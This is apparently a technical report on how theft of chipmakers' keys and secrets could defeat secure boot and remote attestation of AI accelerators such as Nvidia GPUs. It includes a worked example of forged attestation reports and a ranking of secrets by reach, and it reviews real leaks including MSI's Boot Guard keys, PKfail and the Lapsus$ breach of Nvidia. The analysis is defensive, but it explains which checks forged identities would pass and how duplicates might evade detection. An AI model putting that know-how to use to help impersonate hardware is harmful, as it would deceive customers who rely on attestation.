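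A hardware security module (HSM) makes the signing key hard to copy, but an intruder may be able to obtain false identities without copying it. In Caliptra's design, the provisioning authority is an HSM connected to the production line that signs certificate requests from new chips. CHIPS Alliance warns that in version 1.0, someone between the chip and the HSM could submit their own request. Version 2.0 protects the integrity of these requests. An intruder who misused the HSM this way would probably obtain fewer false identities than someone with the key, and the HSM's records might show those identities.

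With the key itself, a thief could create any number of fakes that verifiers would accept as whatever model the authority certifies. AMD's equivalent is the intermediate key that certifies individual processors. Stealing it would affect one processor family, according to the key hierarchy in *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer on the company's TEE.

Nvidia could detect a fake by comparing its identity with production records. A company that registered its own GPUs on delivery could reject one that wasn't on its list. A customer who rents GPUs by the hour has no such list unless the operator supplies it, and the operator may be the attacker.

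### A worked example

Suppose a verifier sends the random number 5820 and checks one GPU against a single attestation report. Only two of the report's records matter here. Nvidia's reference files list the approved VBIOS hash as 41c7 and the approved GSP firmware hash as 9e02. Nobody is known to have carried out these thefts, so the results are inferred from the published design and two assumptions: the altered firmware cannot falsify its own measurement, and the GPU is otherwise sound.

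If nothing has been stolen, the GPU returns a signed report with 5820, 41c7 and 9e02. Its certificates lead to Nvidia's root, and the measurements match, so the verifier correctly accepts it.

With a stolen **firmware-signing key**, the operator installs an altered VBIOS with the hash d3b8. Secure boot accepts it because its signature is valid. The GPU then signs an accurate report containing 5820, d3b8 and 9e02. The certificates and signatures pass, but the verifier rejects the GPU because d3b8 doesn't match the expected 41c7.

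If a thief steals the **firmware-signing and reference keys**, the GPU sends the same accurate report, but the verifier receives a forged reference file that lists d3b8 as the approved value. The file's signature passes, the measurements match, and the verifier accepts a GPU running the thief's firmware.

A thief who steals the **provisioning authority's key** needs neither of the other two keys. A program on an ordinary computer can write a report with the values 5820, 41c7 and 9e02, which the thief can copy from Nvidia's genuine reference files. The program signs the report with a key that the stolen key has indirectly certified, so the verifier accepts the report as coming from a genuine GPU, even though there is no GPU.

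| Check | No theft | Firmware-signing key stolen | Firmware-signing and reference keys stolen | Provisioning authority's key stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Passes | Passes wrongly | Passes wrongly | No chip to boot |
| Random number | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Certificate chain | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes wrongly |
| Report's signature | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes wrongly |
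| Reference file's signature | Passes | Passes | Passes wrongly | Passes |
| Measurements against reference file | Passes | **Fails** | Passes wrongly | Passes wrongly |
| Verdict | Accept | Reject | Accept wrongly | Accept wrongly |

If the altered firmware could write anything in the report, the firmware-signing key alone would be enough, and the second column would have the same outcome as the third. In the last case, the revocation check might help, because Nvidia's server might return "unknown" instead of "good" for a certificate Nvidia never issued. The check is not a dependable defence, because the query identifies a certificate by its issuer and serial number, and the thief chooses the serial number.

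A full check also covers the CPU, whose keys a thief could not get by stealing from Nvidia. In the Intel-based system described in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, the CPU's report would still correctly show that the host cannot read the virtual machine's memory. But the customer's driver would set up an encrypted session with the fake GPU and send it data that the thief could decrypt. The CPU check would therefore protect only data that stayed inside the virtual machine.

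### A database of device secrets

If a chipmaker keeps copies of its chips' secrets, an intruder who steals them can impersonate real chips. Suppose a stolen database held the identity key and fused secret $s$ of each accelerator. The thief could compute the attestation key $\mathrm{KDF}(s, m)$ for any firmware measurements $m$, including those of the latest patched version, so updating the firmware would not stop the impersonation.

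Asad and colleagues recount that researchers, without stealing anything from AMD, exploited flaws in its first-generation SEV-SNP processors to extract the seed behind the attestation keys. The seed was enough to forge attestation reports for any firmware version. A thief who stole a database of such seeds could do the same for every processor in it.

These impersonations could pass checks that would expose an invented chip. The maker certified the identity, so it would match production records and a customer's list of registered GPUs. The thief would not need to touch the real chip, but would have to send the report to a verifier that would accept that chip. Secure boot would still work on the real chip.

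The most likely clue is one identity appearing in two places. The results in Nvidia's list include a unique ID for each GPU, so a service that receives many reports might detect the same GPU attesting from two data centres. There would be no conflict to detect if the real GPU were switched off or scrapped. AMD's Versioned Loaded Endorsement Keys make duplicates even harder to detect. According to Asad and colleagues, the certificates for these keys leave out the chip's ID because some cloud providers do not want customers to identify individual processors. A thief with a provider's seed could pose as one of its processors without claiming a particular chip's certificate.

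The number of chips a theft affects depends on which secrets the maker kept, and Nvidia may have kept none for the H100. Intel's store of Root Provisioning Keys would be more valuable to a thief, although what the thief could certify with those keys alone is disputed.

A Caliptra chip can derive a second identity from randomness that its owner adds. This protects the owner if the factory secret was stolen earlier. But the owner has to register the new identity safely, since the thief could use the factory secret to vouch for a false one. CHIPS Alliance therefore says registration must resist remote interception. The method also fails if an attacker reads the fuses after the owner has added the randomness, for example while the chip is away for repair.

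### The key of an online attestation service

A thief with the key that signs an attestation service's tokens could certify that a GPU had passed attestation when it had failed or did not exist. They would need no other secret to deceive a customer who relies only on the token. CENSUS warns that, with Intel's service, the root of trust moves from the hardware to the service unless customers check the token against the original evidence. The consultancy also found a bug in that service, so a verdict can be unreliable even without a theft.

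Many customers may depend on such a key. Nvidia's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* describes the company's online service as the most secure option and the simplest to operate. This may be right for customers who would make mistakes in their own checks, but relying on the service also makes its key more valuable to a thief.

Nvidia limits the damage in two ways. The certificates for its tokens last only 24 hours, so a thief who copied one signing key could use it for a day at most. After that, they would need lasting access to the service or the key that signs its certificates. Nvidia also runs the service in an attested TEE, which should make the key hard to copy even for someone who controls the server. But the service then relies on the same kind of protection it is supposed to verify, so a flaw in the underlying processor's TEE could expose the key.

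A second verification service protects against a stolen token key only if the customer receives its result separately. Intel describes its own service and Nvidia's as two independent verifiers. A stolen Nvidia token key would let a thief falsify the GPU's result but not the CPU's. But Intel's service can put both results in one token, so a thief with Intel's token key could falsify both.

A forged token would look genuine. The service's operator could search its logs for a matching request, but would first need to get the token from a customer. Customers could also ask for the GPU's original evidence and check a sample of it themselves.

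### Debug-unlock credentials

Chips have debugging and test functions that let makers examine faulty chips, and these functions can expose internal data. Makers normally lock them in the chips they sell. The secret that unlocks them may be a password or a key that signs an unlock request, and it may work on one chip or on a whole product line. Nvidia has published little about how it controls access to these functions.

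With a stolen credential, a thief could get the chip to accept an unlock request. The thief would usually also need physical access to the chip or its board, which limits them to one machine at a time. An operator who already owns thousands of GPUs has that access, but would still have to avoid detection.

Attestation should reveal an unlocked chip. *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), a talk by engineers from Nvidia and Microsoft, lists the fuses that enable debugging and the state of the debug interfaces among the H100's measurements. Nvidia's verification results also show whether debugging is on. Caliptra goes further and uses the debug state to calculate its keys, as the formula above shows. In its 2023 review of Caliptra, the security consultancy NCC Group set out to check that certificates issued under debugging would not lead back to the identity the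 maker had signed.

The greater danger is that the thief uses debugging to copy a secret, then locks the chip again. The chip's later reports would accurately show that debugging was off, while the thief used the copied secret elsewhere. CHIPS Alliance lists extracting device secrets through debug and test functions as a threat, and requires the chip to control access to both. If those controls fail, a thief with a debug credential could build a database of device secrets, one chip at a time.

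### Firmware encryption keys, source code and circuit designs

A thief with a firmware encryption key can read encrypted firmware but cannot sign a new version. In 2020, researchers extracted the key that encrypts microcode updates for several Intel processors (microcode is the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions). They did not find the signing key, and according to TechRadar's *Intel may have just shed its most intimate CPU secrets*, Intel said that the private key used to authenticate microcode is not in the chip. But an attacker who decrypts a security update may learn how to exploit the flaw it repairs, as Goodin (2020) explains in *In a first, researchers extract secret key*. Machines that have not yet installed the update are then at risk.

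Whether a thief could forge firmware with a stolen decryption key depends on how the maker authenticates its firmware. Nvidia says its GPUs have used AES authentication for firmware since the V100. AES uses the same secret key to create and check an authentication code, so if a design relied on AES alone, every chip would have to contain a key that could be used to forge firmware. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list public-key authentication as well as encryption for Hopper, so a stolen decryption key should not be enough to forge firmware on Hopper.

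Intel's fuse encryption key covers a whole processor generation. A thief who had it would still need to read the encrypted secrets out of each chip, which requires physical access or another flaw, but the fuses in every chip of that generation would have lost one layer of protection.

#### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured everything except the key. A system that relies on a secret design is not very safe even before the design leaks, because many engineers and suppliers see it and anyone who buys the product can examine it. A key is easier to protect, since the maker can give it to very few people and replace it if it leaks.

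Modern roots of trust often follow this principle. The *Threat Model* of OpenPRoT, an open-source firmware project, treats knowledge of the design as public and only knowledge of the signing keys as critical. Intel likewise said in 2020 that it did not rely on obscuring the information the researchers had reached. Nvidia encrypts its firmware, but this doesn't break the principle if the GPU would remain secure without the encryption.

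Real designs contain mistakes, so they can fall short of Kerckhoffs's standard for a sound design. A thief with the source code can look for these mistakes without first reconstructing the code from a chip. The attack that extracted AMD's seed exploited both a flaw in how the read-only code decrypted firmware and missing write protection on some fuses. Complete design files would probably make such mistakes easier to find.

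A thief who copies a secret design can search it for flaws. Honest researchers could find and report the same flaws if the maker published the design, but after a theft they still cannot read it. The thief may therefore have years to use a flaw before anyone else finds it. If the flaw is in read-only code, the maker may be unable to repair chips already sold.

Petrie points out that a flawed firmware release can remain usable indefinitely on chips whose owners have not raised the minimum version number. A thief with the source code of every release could search all of them, including old ones, for a flaw and then install the vulnerable version. Because that version is genuine, the thief would not need to forge a signature. A verifier would see which version was running but might not know that it was dangerous.

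### Theft and planted backdoors

An intruder with access to a chipmaker's systems could change the product instead of copying secrets. Petrie notes that an attacker could get malicious firmware onto chips by stealing the signing key or by persuading an employee to add a backdoor, a hidden way around the chip's protections.

A backdoor in an official release would defeat attestation without any forgery. The maker would sign the firmware, publish its measurements and distribute it to customers, so every check in the worked example would pass. Asad and colleagues note that attestation proves which code a machine loaded, not that the code is correct. They list the absence of backdoors in the silicon and the security of AMD's root keys as separate things an AMD customer must trust, and securing the keys better does not address a backdoor in the circuits.

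An intruder needs only brief access to copy a key, and the maker may never notice, but the intruder must then use the key against each target. To plant a backdoor, an intruder must change code or circuits without reviewers noticing. The backdoor can then spread to every customer through normal sales and updates, but each copy contains evidence that an investigator might find. The maker can remove a backdoor from firmware with an update, but one in the silicon may remain for the life of the chip.

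Some intrusions fall between the two. An intruder who cannot copy a key out of an HSM might still send it a malicious file to sign, and so get firmware that secure boot accepts. Attestation could still expose this firmware, because it would not appear in the maker's genuine reference measurements.

### Secrets ranked by reach

The table ranks the secrets by how many chips or customers a single theft could affect, from most to fewest. The order is a judgement, because makers do not publish the scope of most keys. For example, a provisioning key that covered only one factory's output might belong below a firmware-signing key for a whole GPU generation.

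| Stolen secret | Reach | What else the thief needs | How easily others could detect its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online attestation service's key | All GPUs that the service verifies, for up to 24 hours with one Nvidia signing key | A way to give the customer a false token | Hard: needs the service's logs or a separate check of the GPU's evidence |
| Provisioning authority's key | Any number of fake chips, probably of one model | A way to direct customers to the fake | Hard: needs production records or a list of known chips |
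| Firmware-signing key | Probably one product line or generation | A way to install firmware on each target | Fairly easy if measurements are reliable; hard if the firmware can falsify them |
| Key for reference measurements | Probably one product line, but with little effect alone | The firmware-signing key and a way to deliver false files | Moderate: somebody must compare the false file with the genuine one |
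| Database of device secrets | Every chip whose secrets the maker kept | A verifier that accepts the chip in question | Hard, unless the same identity appears in two places |
| Debug-unlock credentials | Up to one product line, but one chip at a time | Usually physical access | Easy while debugging is on; hard after the thief has copied a secret |
| Firmware encryption keys, source code and designs | One or more product lines, but only if the thief finds a flaw | An exploitable flaw and access to the target | Very hard: studying a copy leaves no trace on any chip |

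## What happened when Intel Boot Guard keys leaked from MSI?

In 2023, a criminal gang broke into MSI, a Taiwanese maker of laptops and motherboards, and published much of what it took. The files included private keys for Boot Guard, Intel's secure-boot system for PCs, and those keys covered 116 MSI products. MSI could not replace them on machines it had already sold. AI accelerators probably anchor their secure boot in much the same way, so the case gives some idea of what would happen if a chipmaker lost its firmware-signing keys.

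### How Boot Guard checks a PC's firmware

Intel provides the Boot Guard mechanism, but each PC maker provides the keys for its own firmware. Binarly's *Leaked Intel Boot Guard Keys* (2022), from a company that specialises in firmware security, and *Intel® Boot Guard*, a chapter of an online firmware guide, describe the sequence:

1. The processor checks the Authenticated Code Module, a small program that Intel writes and signs. A hash inside the processor ties the module to Intel's key.
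2. The module reads the Key Manifest, a file signed by the PC maker. It hashes the maker's public key and compares the result with a value in the chipset's fuses. If they match, it checks the file's signature.
3. The Key Manifest contains the hash of a second public key. The module uses that key to check another signed file, the Boot Policy Manifest.
4. The Boot Policy Manifest contains a hash of the Initial Boot Block, the first part of the PC's firmware. If the hash is right, the module starts the block.
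5. The Initial Boot Block checks the rest of the firmware, using whatever method the PC maker has chosen.

Every PC with Boot Guard depends on Intel's key for step 1. The PC maker burns the hash used in step 2 into the fuses during manufacturing, so its keys matter only on machines with the matching hash.

### Why a leaked key stays dangerous

The second manifest can help PC makers recover from some key leaks. According to Binarly, a maker could use one Key Manifest key for a whole series of products and a different Boot Policy Manifest key for each model. If a Boot Policy Manifest key leaked, the maker could create a new one, put its hash in a new Key Manifest and send out a firmware update. The machines would also have to refuse the old Key Manifest, presumably by checking its security version number.

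If the upper key leaks, an update does not help. Suppose a laptop's fuses hold the value 6b1e, the hash of its maker's public key for the Key Manifest. After a leak, the maker creates a new key pair whose public key has the hash c204. The laptop rejects firmware signed with the new key because c204 does not match 6b1e. It still accepts firmware signed with the old key, even if a thief signed it. The maker can use the new key in future laptops, but owners of the old ones would need new hardware.

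Some makers had given up the benefit of having two levels of keys even before any leak. Binarly examined Lenovo's public firmware and found ThinkCentre and IdeaCentre desktops that used the same key for both manifests, so anyone who stole the lower key would also have had the upper one.

### The break-in and the publication

BleepingComputer dates the attack on MSI to March 2023. A gang calling itself Money Message listed MSI on its leak site in early April and posted screenshots of company databases. According to Security Affairs (2023), the gang said it had private keys and source code, including a framework for developing PC firmware. It claimed to have 1.5 terabytes of data in all. HotHardware's *Ransomware Gang Chases $4 Million Windfall From MSI* reports that the gang gave the company five days to pay $4 million.

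MSI confirmed the attack within days. It said that it had noticed unusual network activity, started recovery work and told the authorities, and that it expected no significant financial impact. It also urged customers to download firmware only from its official website. That advice was sensible if MSI feared forged updates, but its statement did not mention keys, even though the gang had already claimed to have some.

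The gang said MSI did not pay, and by early May the stolen files were appearing on the leak site. On 5 May, Binarly's chief executive, Alex Matrosov, announced that the leaked source code contained two kinds of private key. MSI used **image-signing keys** to sign firmware updates so that its update tools would accept them. It used **Boot Guard keys** to sign the two manifests that the hardware checks at start-up. A forger with both kinds of key for one product could make an update that passed the update tool's check and then the hardware's. A forger with only the Boot Guard keys would need another way to write to the chip that stores the firmware.

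Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (July 2023) also examined whether the intruders had inserted malicious code into MSI's official updates. Binarly compared the firmware images on MSI's website with earlier releases and concluded that the intruders had not.

### 116 products or 166?

Reports agree that the image-signing keys covered 57 products, but differ on whether the Boot Guard keys covered 116 or 166. The higher figure appeared in an early tweet by Matrosov, which TechPowerUp quotes, and again in Binarly's July analysis. But Binarly's published list of affected devices contained 116, according to BleepingComputer. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) also gives 116. The correct figure is almost certainly 116, and 166 looks like a typing error that Binarly later copied.

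Matrosov and Pagani also count four Boot Guard keys for the 116 products and 27 image-signing keys for the 57. On average, a Boot Guard key covered 29 products and an image-signing key about two. These figures count product models; nobody seems to have published the number of individual machines, which must be far higher.

### Whose keys were they?

Matrosov said at first that the leak affected the whole Intel ecosystem. Intel told BleepingComputer that the system manufacturer generates Boot Guard keys of this type and that "these are not Intel signing keys." Nobody has contradicted Intel about the four keys that covered MSI's own products.

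Matrosov's wider claim was based largely on another key in the MSI files, which Binarly calls the Intel OEM Platform Key. The researchers found the same key in leaked source code from ASUS and in devices from HP, Lenovo, AOPEN, CompuLab and Star Labs. On the platforms that use it, the key signs several parts of the firmware. It can also sign tokens that unlock debugging over USB, and Binarly considered it more powerful than a Boot Guard key. However, Binarly thought it might be left over from pre-production work, and that production hardware should be protected against such keys. Matrosov and Pagani later counted 14 devices from several manufacturers that use the key. This is a real problem for their owners, but a much smaller one than the first announcements suggested. The count covers only firmware that Binarly had collected, so the true number may be higher.

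Intel later gave a fuller account in *Chips & Salsa Episode 59*, saying that, to its knowledge, no Intel production signing key has leaked, and that it keeps those keys in hardware security modules (HSMs). According to Intel, the Intel keys in the various leaks were test keys, which it gives to PC makers to help them develop firmware, and some of these "have ended up in production systems." Binarly is more critical, saying that Intel distributed Boot Guard keys with its reference code and that several vendors then used them in real products.

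The two accounts are compatible, since Intel's production keys may well have stayed safe while its customers sold machines that relied on sample keys. For the owner of one of those machines, it makes little difference that the key was only meant for testing. A sample key may even be worse than a stolen one, because many companies have copies from the start.

### What MSI and Intel could do

The image-signing keys were the easier problem. Kaspersky's *MSI leak* says that MSI could revoke them, but that the threat would take months or years to fade, and would do so only if owners safely installed the right updates. Schneier on Security's *Micro-Star International Signing Key Stolen* (2023) quotes press reporting that MSI, unlike Dell, HP and many larger makers, had no automated patching process and so could not revoke keys the way those companies could.

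Kaspersky saw no remedy for the leaked Boot Guard keys except extra protection until the machines go out of use. Intel could hardly block the keys, because the fuses in each machine accept only one Key Manifest key. A PC that rejected that key would also reject MSI's genuine firmware and would presumably fail to start.

Despite the warnings, no public report seems to describe an attack that used MSI's leaked keys. One reason may be that an attacker needs more than the keys. Kaspersky points out that installing false firmware on a PC also takes administrator access and fairly conspicuous update tools, and a criminal with that much control can usually steal passwords or encrypt files without touching the firmware.

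An attack using the leaked keys would be hard to notice. Malicious firmware starts before the operating system and any antivirus program, and it remains after the hard drive is replaced. If it carried a genuine signature, Boot Guard would accept it. BleepingComputer notes that skilled attackers had already used malicious firmware, including CosmicStrand and BlackLotus, so some groups have both the ability and the interest. The lack of reported attacks is reasonable evidence against widespread criminal use, but only weak evidence against a few careful intrusions by a spy agency.

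### Other leaks of PC firmware keys

#### The Alder Lake leak, 2022

About six months before the MSI attack, a GitHub user published 6 gigabytes of data about firmware for Alder Lake, Intel's 12th-generation processors. The files combined Intel reference code, code from the firmware company Insyde and code for Lenovo machines. Matrosov and Pagani say it remains unclear whether the user acted by mistake or maliciously.

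The files contained Boot Guard private keys for both manifests. In November 2022, Binarly found no device that used them. It thought such devices would most likely never turn up, because a setting in the leaked files suggested that the keys were for debugging builds. By July 2023, however, Binarly had found Intel and Supermicro devices with one of the leaked keys, and Matrosov and Pagani now count 47 affected products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel. The first assessment was careful but wrong, because the researchers could search only the firmware they had and nobody kept a public record of which products used which key.

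#### PKfail, 2024

PKfail concerns UEFI Secure Boot, a separate check that runs after Boot Guard's. UEFI is the standard for modern PC start-up firmware, and Secure Boot controls which operating-system loaders and other add-on programs may run. Its master key is the Platform Key, whose public half is stored in the PC's firmware.

AMI, a company that writes firmware for many PC makers, supplied test Platform Keys with its code. It labelled them "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK", and the PC makers were supposed to replace them with their own, but many did not. In January 2023, someone posted the private half of one of these keys on GitHub, along with source code from AMI and the hardware maker AAeon. According to Schneier on Security's *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (2024), only a four-character password protected the key. The key stayed online for about six months.

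Binarly made the problem public in July 2024. The leaked key covered more than 200 device models, according to Schneier on Security, while Security Boulevard's *PKfail* (2024) gives a total of more than 800 for all the untrusted keys. In a later version of their talk, given in October 2025, Matrosov and Pagani reported on about 80,000 firmware images from more than ten years. One in ten used one of 22 test keys. They list five keys in detail, the most widely used of which was in 483 products. Each of the five kept appearing in new firmware for between two and nine years, and the oldest first appeared in 2012. Binarly also let the public submit firmware for checking, and Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) reports untrusted keys in submissions from cash machines, payment terminals and voting machines as well as PCs.

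A maker can replace a Platform Key with a firmware update, because the key is not stored in fuses. After the announcement, the number of affected devices fell sharply, and Matrosov and Pagani found almost no new firmware with the test keys in 2025. But Intel's *PKFail* (2024) says that all Intel products on Binarly's list had reached the end of their supported life and would receive no updates.

#### Clevo, 2025

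Clevo builds laptops and firmware that other brands sell under their own names. In March 2025, the developer Thierry Laurion alerted Binarly to a discovery on a firmware forum. One of Clevo's public update packages contained the private Boot Guard keys for both manifests, in a program whose file name described its purpose. Clevo had distributed the keys itself, so the leak did not involve theft.

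Binarly's *Boot Guard cannot be trusted on multiple Clevo-based devices* (2025) lists 15 firmware images that rely on the keys. Twelve are for eight Gigabyte models, one is for an XPG laptop, and two have only generic names. Their release dates run from March 2023 to February 2025.

In October, CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, published the notice *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025). Clevo had reportedly withdrawn the package but had not announced a fix. The notice listed seven of 25 organisations as "not affected". The other 18, including Clevo and Gigabyte, were still listed as "unknown" months after CERT/CC first contacted them.

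| Leak | Private keys exposed | Products known to rely on them | How long the keys stayed in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder Lake, 2022 | 5 Boot Guard keys and 1 for sensor firmware | 47 | On machines already sold, for the life of the machine |
| MSI, 2023 | 4 Boot Guard keys | 116 | For the life of the machine |
| | 27 image-signing keys | 57 | Months or years, depending on updates |
| | 1 Intel OEM key | 14 | Unknown |
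| PKfail, 2024 | 1 Platform Key | More than 200, or more than 800 with the other test keys | Two to nine years in new firmware for each of five test keys; longer on machines without updates |
| Clevo, 2025 | 2 Boot Guard keys | 15 firmware images | Firmware dated March 2023 to February 2025; for the life of the machine |

Manufacturers have also kept using leaked keys in new firmware. In Matrosov and Pagani's collection, the share of firmware that used leaked Boot Guard keys peaked around 2023, but some firmware released in 2025 still used them, even without counting Clevo's. A manufacturer updating an old model has to use the old key because the machine accepts only firmware signed with it.

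### How far the comparison with AI accelerators goes

**Trust in fuses** is the part of the MSI case that applies most directly to AI accelerators. An accelerator whose fuses hold a hash of its maker's public key has the same weakness as an MSI laptop, unless its designers planned for a leak. Caliptra's designers planned for one by giving the maker several keys that it can retire one by one. If one key were stolen, the maker could switch to another, unless the thief had taken them all. It is not publicly known whether Nvidia's GPUs allow this.

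**Careless storage** is a risk for AI accelerators too, though perhaps a smaller one. In all four leaks, the private keys were stored with source code or development tools, and nobody had to extract a key from an HSM. Kaspersky criticises MSI for this, saying a company of its size should have kept its firmware-signing keys in HSMs or on isolated computers. Large chipmakers probably do better, as Intel says it does, but their engineers also need to sign test firmware every day. A test key becomes a serious risk if chips on sale accept it, and PC makers failed to prevent this for more than a decade.

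Revocation may be faster for accelerators. MSI's customers were individuals who had to find and install updates themselves, while a few large cloud companies run a big share of AI chips and have staff to update them. This advantage disappears if the operator is the attacker, because an operator with a stolen key would avoid any update that retired it.

The main difference is how much hardware one key covers. MSI makes boards and computers around other companies' chips, and its Boot Guard keys worked only on its own products. An accelerator maker's firmware-signing key probably works on every chip in a product line, whoever built the server. The closest equivalent in a PC is the Intel key that signs the Authenticated Code Module in step 1, and nobody has reported a leak of that key. A key theft from a company like Nvidia would therefore probably reach further than the MSI leak did.

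Makers can limit this reach by using more keys. Matrosov and Pagani found 178 different Platform Keys in Lenovo's firmware from 2021 to 2025, and only seven in Acer's. A leak of one Lenovo key would affect fewer machines, but Lenovo has many more keys to track and guard.

Accelerators have one clear advantage over PCs, which is attestation. Customers of confidential computing have a remote verifier, which may catch forged firmware that secure boot accepts. Few PC owners have one, so forged firmware with a valid signature usually faces no further check.

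MSI's customers learned of the theft because the gang wanted money and published the files when MSI did not pay. Publication made the keys available to anyone, but it also let Binarly identify the affected products within days. A thief who wanted to use an accelerator maker's keys would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the maker's customers might go on trusting those keys for years.

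## What have intruders taken from chipmakers and other holders of keys?

Intruders have broken into chip designers as well as computer makers such as MSI, and have taken source code, circuit designs and passwords. Nobody has shown that they took root-of-trust keys. But in other industries, spies have stolen keys from suppliers to reach the suppliers' customers, and a similar theft would be the greater danger for AI accelerators.

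### AMD and Intel

In March 2020, AMD disclosed that someone had stolen files about its current and future graphics chips. The thief had contacted the company in December 2019, and some of the files had since appeared on GitHub, which removed them at AMD's request. According to the news site TorrentFreak, they contained hardware source code, the text from which engineers generate a chip's circuits, for two generations of gaming GPU and the graphics part of an Xbox console. The thief told TorrentFreak that the files were stored unencrypted on a hacked computer, valued them at $100 million, and threatened to publish the rest if nobody bought them.

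AMD said that the stolen files were not core to the competitiveness or security of its graphics products, and no report of the theft mentions keys. If AMD is right, the files probably did not include the security subsystem, though outsiders cannot check those that the thief never published.

Two later claims of theft from AMD turned out to be less serious than they first seemed. In June 2022, a gang called RansomHouse said it had about 450 gigabytes of AMD's data, and AMD said it was investigating. In June 2024, a hacker known as IntelBroker offered to sell source code, firmware and plans for future products. AMD concluded that the hacker had accessed a limited amount of information on a vendor's website about specifications for assembling certain products.

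The Intel files leaked in August 2020 were more closely related to a root of trust. Till Kottmann, a Swiss software engineer, published about 20 gigabytes of confidential files from an anonymous source who claimed to have broken into Intel. The files included source code for start-up firmware, debugging tools, and guides and tools for the Management Engine, a separate processor that handles much of the security on Intel's platforms. Kottmann's list of the contents also included an encrypted archive labelled as a development kit for Boot Guard.

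Intel doubted there had been a break-in. It said the files seemed to come from its Resource and Design Center, a website for customers and partners, and that someone with a valid account had probably downloaded and shared them. No one has reported that the files contained Intel's production signing keys. Intel has to share much of this material because other companies cannot build computers without it. A chipmaker's own security cannot protect documents that hundreds of partners also hold, but the chipmaker does not have to share its private keys, because no partner needs them.

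### Lapsus$ and Nvidia, 2022

The most serious confirmed break-in at a maker of AI accelerators happened in February 2022, when a gang called Lapsus$ got into Nvidia's network. Nvidia confirmed that the intruders took employees' credentials and some proprietary information. The breach affected more than 71,000 employees, according to *NVIDIA Probes Gentlemen Ransomware Leak-Site Claim* (Ferris, 2026). The gang claimed to have a terabyte of data. The security company Sophos wrote that this apparently included card schematics, internal documents, and driver and firmware code.

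Lapsus$ threatened to publish its folder of hardware files unless Nvidia released a firmware update removing a limiter from the whole 30 series of gaming cards. The limiter slowed the cards down when they mined cryptocurrency, and the gang also offered to sell a way around it. Someone with the firmware-signing key could have written and signed the update without Nvidia's help, so the demand suggests that the gang did not have that key. This is only weak evidence, since extortionists may ask for things they could do themselves.

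The gang published some of the data, including source code for DLSS, Nvidia's image-enhancement software, but apparently not the whole terabyte. It also advertised material about Falcon, the family of small control processors that Nvidia had long relied on for firmware security. If the claim was true, the thieves had designs from the security subsystem and could have searched them for flaws. But there has been no sign of the firmware-signing key. Hobbyists have wanted to run modified firmware on Nvidia's GPUs for years, and would probably have used a published key within days. A key that the thieves kept or sold privately would not have shown up this way.

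SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked*, a commentary from the time, treated the theft as a national security issue because the designs could help Chinese companies catch up with Nvidia. A gang was able to carry out the theft, and in 2023 a London jury found that two teenagers had taken part in its attacks, including the one on Nvidia.

#### Why the stolen certificates did not endanger the GPUs

The published files also contained two code-signing certificates with their private keys. Nvidia had used them to sign Windows drivers, the programs that let the operating system control a device. Within days, security researchers found malware that carried Nvidia's signature, including hacking tools such as Mimikatz, which steals passwords from a computer's memory.

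Both certificates had expired, one in 2014 and the other in 2018, but Windows still accepts some drivers signed with expired certificates so that old hardware keeps working. Microsoft could block the certificates, but blocking them completely would also have stopped Nvidia's genuine older drivers. MSI faced a similar problem with its Boot Guard keys, although Windows users could at least replace Nvidia's older drivers with newer ones.

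These keys could not make a GPU accept altered firmware, because a different machine checks a different signature:

- **For a driver,** Windows does the checking, on the computer's main processor. It accepts a certificate that leads back to an authority Microsoft trusts. The malware therefore worked even on computers that had no Nvidia hardware.
- **For on-chip firmware,** the GPU does the checking. It has no use for Microsoft's list of authorities, and recognises only Nvidia's own firmware keys.

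The H100's main GSP firmware comes in the same package as the driver, but it has its own signature. A thief with a driver certificate could alter the firmware in the package but couldn't get the GPU to run it.

The theft is still a bad sign for the safety of other keys. Nvidia had left private keys where intruders could copy them, years after it stopped using them to sign new drivers. It may well guard its firmware-signing keys far better, but there is no public evidence either way.

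### The claims of 2026

Nvidia and its partners had at least three security incidents or claims between May and November 2026, and another in December. The first concerned GeForce NOW, a cloud gaming service. A hacker said they had stolen millions of users' records, but HKU's *NVIDIA confirms GeForce NOW data breach affecting Armenian users* (2026) quotes Nvidia as saying the problem was limited to a partner's systems in Armenia. The stolen data included names, email addresses and dates of birth, and was unrelated to chips.

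Nvidia found unauthorised activity between 4 and 20 October on Brev, its cloud platform where developers rent GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys*. The intruders may have seen SSH keys, which give access to customers' remote machines. Nvidia replaced the keys and found no evidence that anyone had misused them. An SSH key cannot sign firmware or certify a chip, but a thief could have used one to read whatever a customer kept on the machine, without attacking the root of trust.

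#### The Gentlemen

On 18 November, a ransomware gang called The Gentlemen added Nvidia to the website where it names its victims and threatened to publish data on 28 November, but offered no proof. Matthews (2026) reports in *Hacking Group Says It Breached Nvidia* that the listing had Nvidia's logo, its revenue and a countdown, with the words "DATA INFO – SOON" where a description of the files would normally be. Aras Nazarovas, a researcher at the news site Cybernews, said the gang had exaggerated before, named the wrong victims and reused old data. Nazarovas expected either misattributed data or a small breach.

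An Nvidia spokesperson responded that the company was investigating an incident that might have affected a third-party partner, and that "we have found no indication that NVIDIA systems or networks were affected," according to Velasco (2026), in *Hackers Give NVIDIA Until November 28 As Ransomware Gang Threatens Data Leak*. The statement does not rule out that a partner lost Nvidia files.

One candidate is Jentech Precision Industrial, a Taiwanese company that makes heat spreaders and other cooling parts for chips. The Gentlemen had listed Jentech since 6 October and claimed more than 9 terabytes of its data, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Zsarolók célkeresztjébe került az Nvidia* (2026), a Hungarian report. Jentech is one of the companies that build parts for MGX, Nvidia's modular server design. The link is plausible, but neither Nvidia nor the gang has confirmed it. A maker of cooling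 parts needs to know a chip's dimensions and how much heat it gives off, but has no obvious reason to hold firmware, let alone signing keys.

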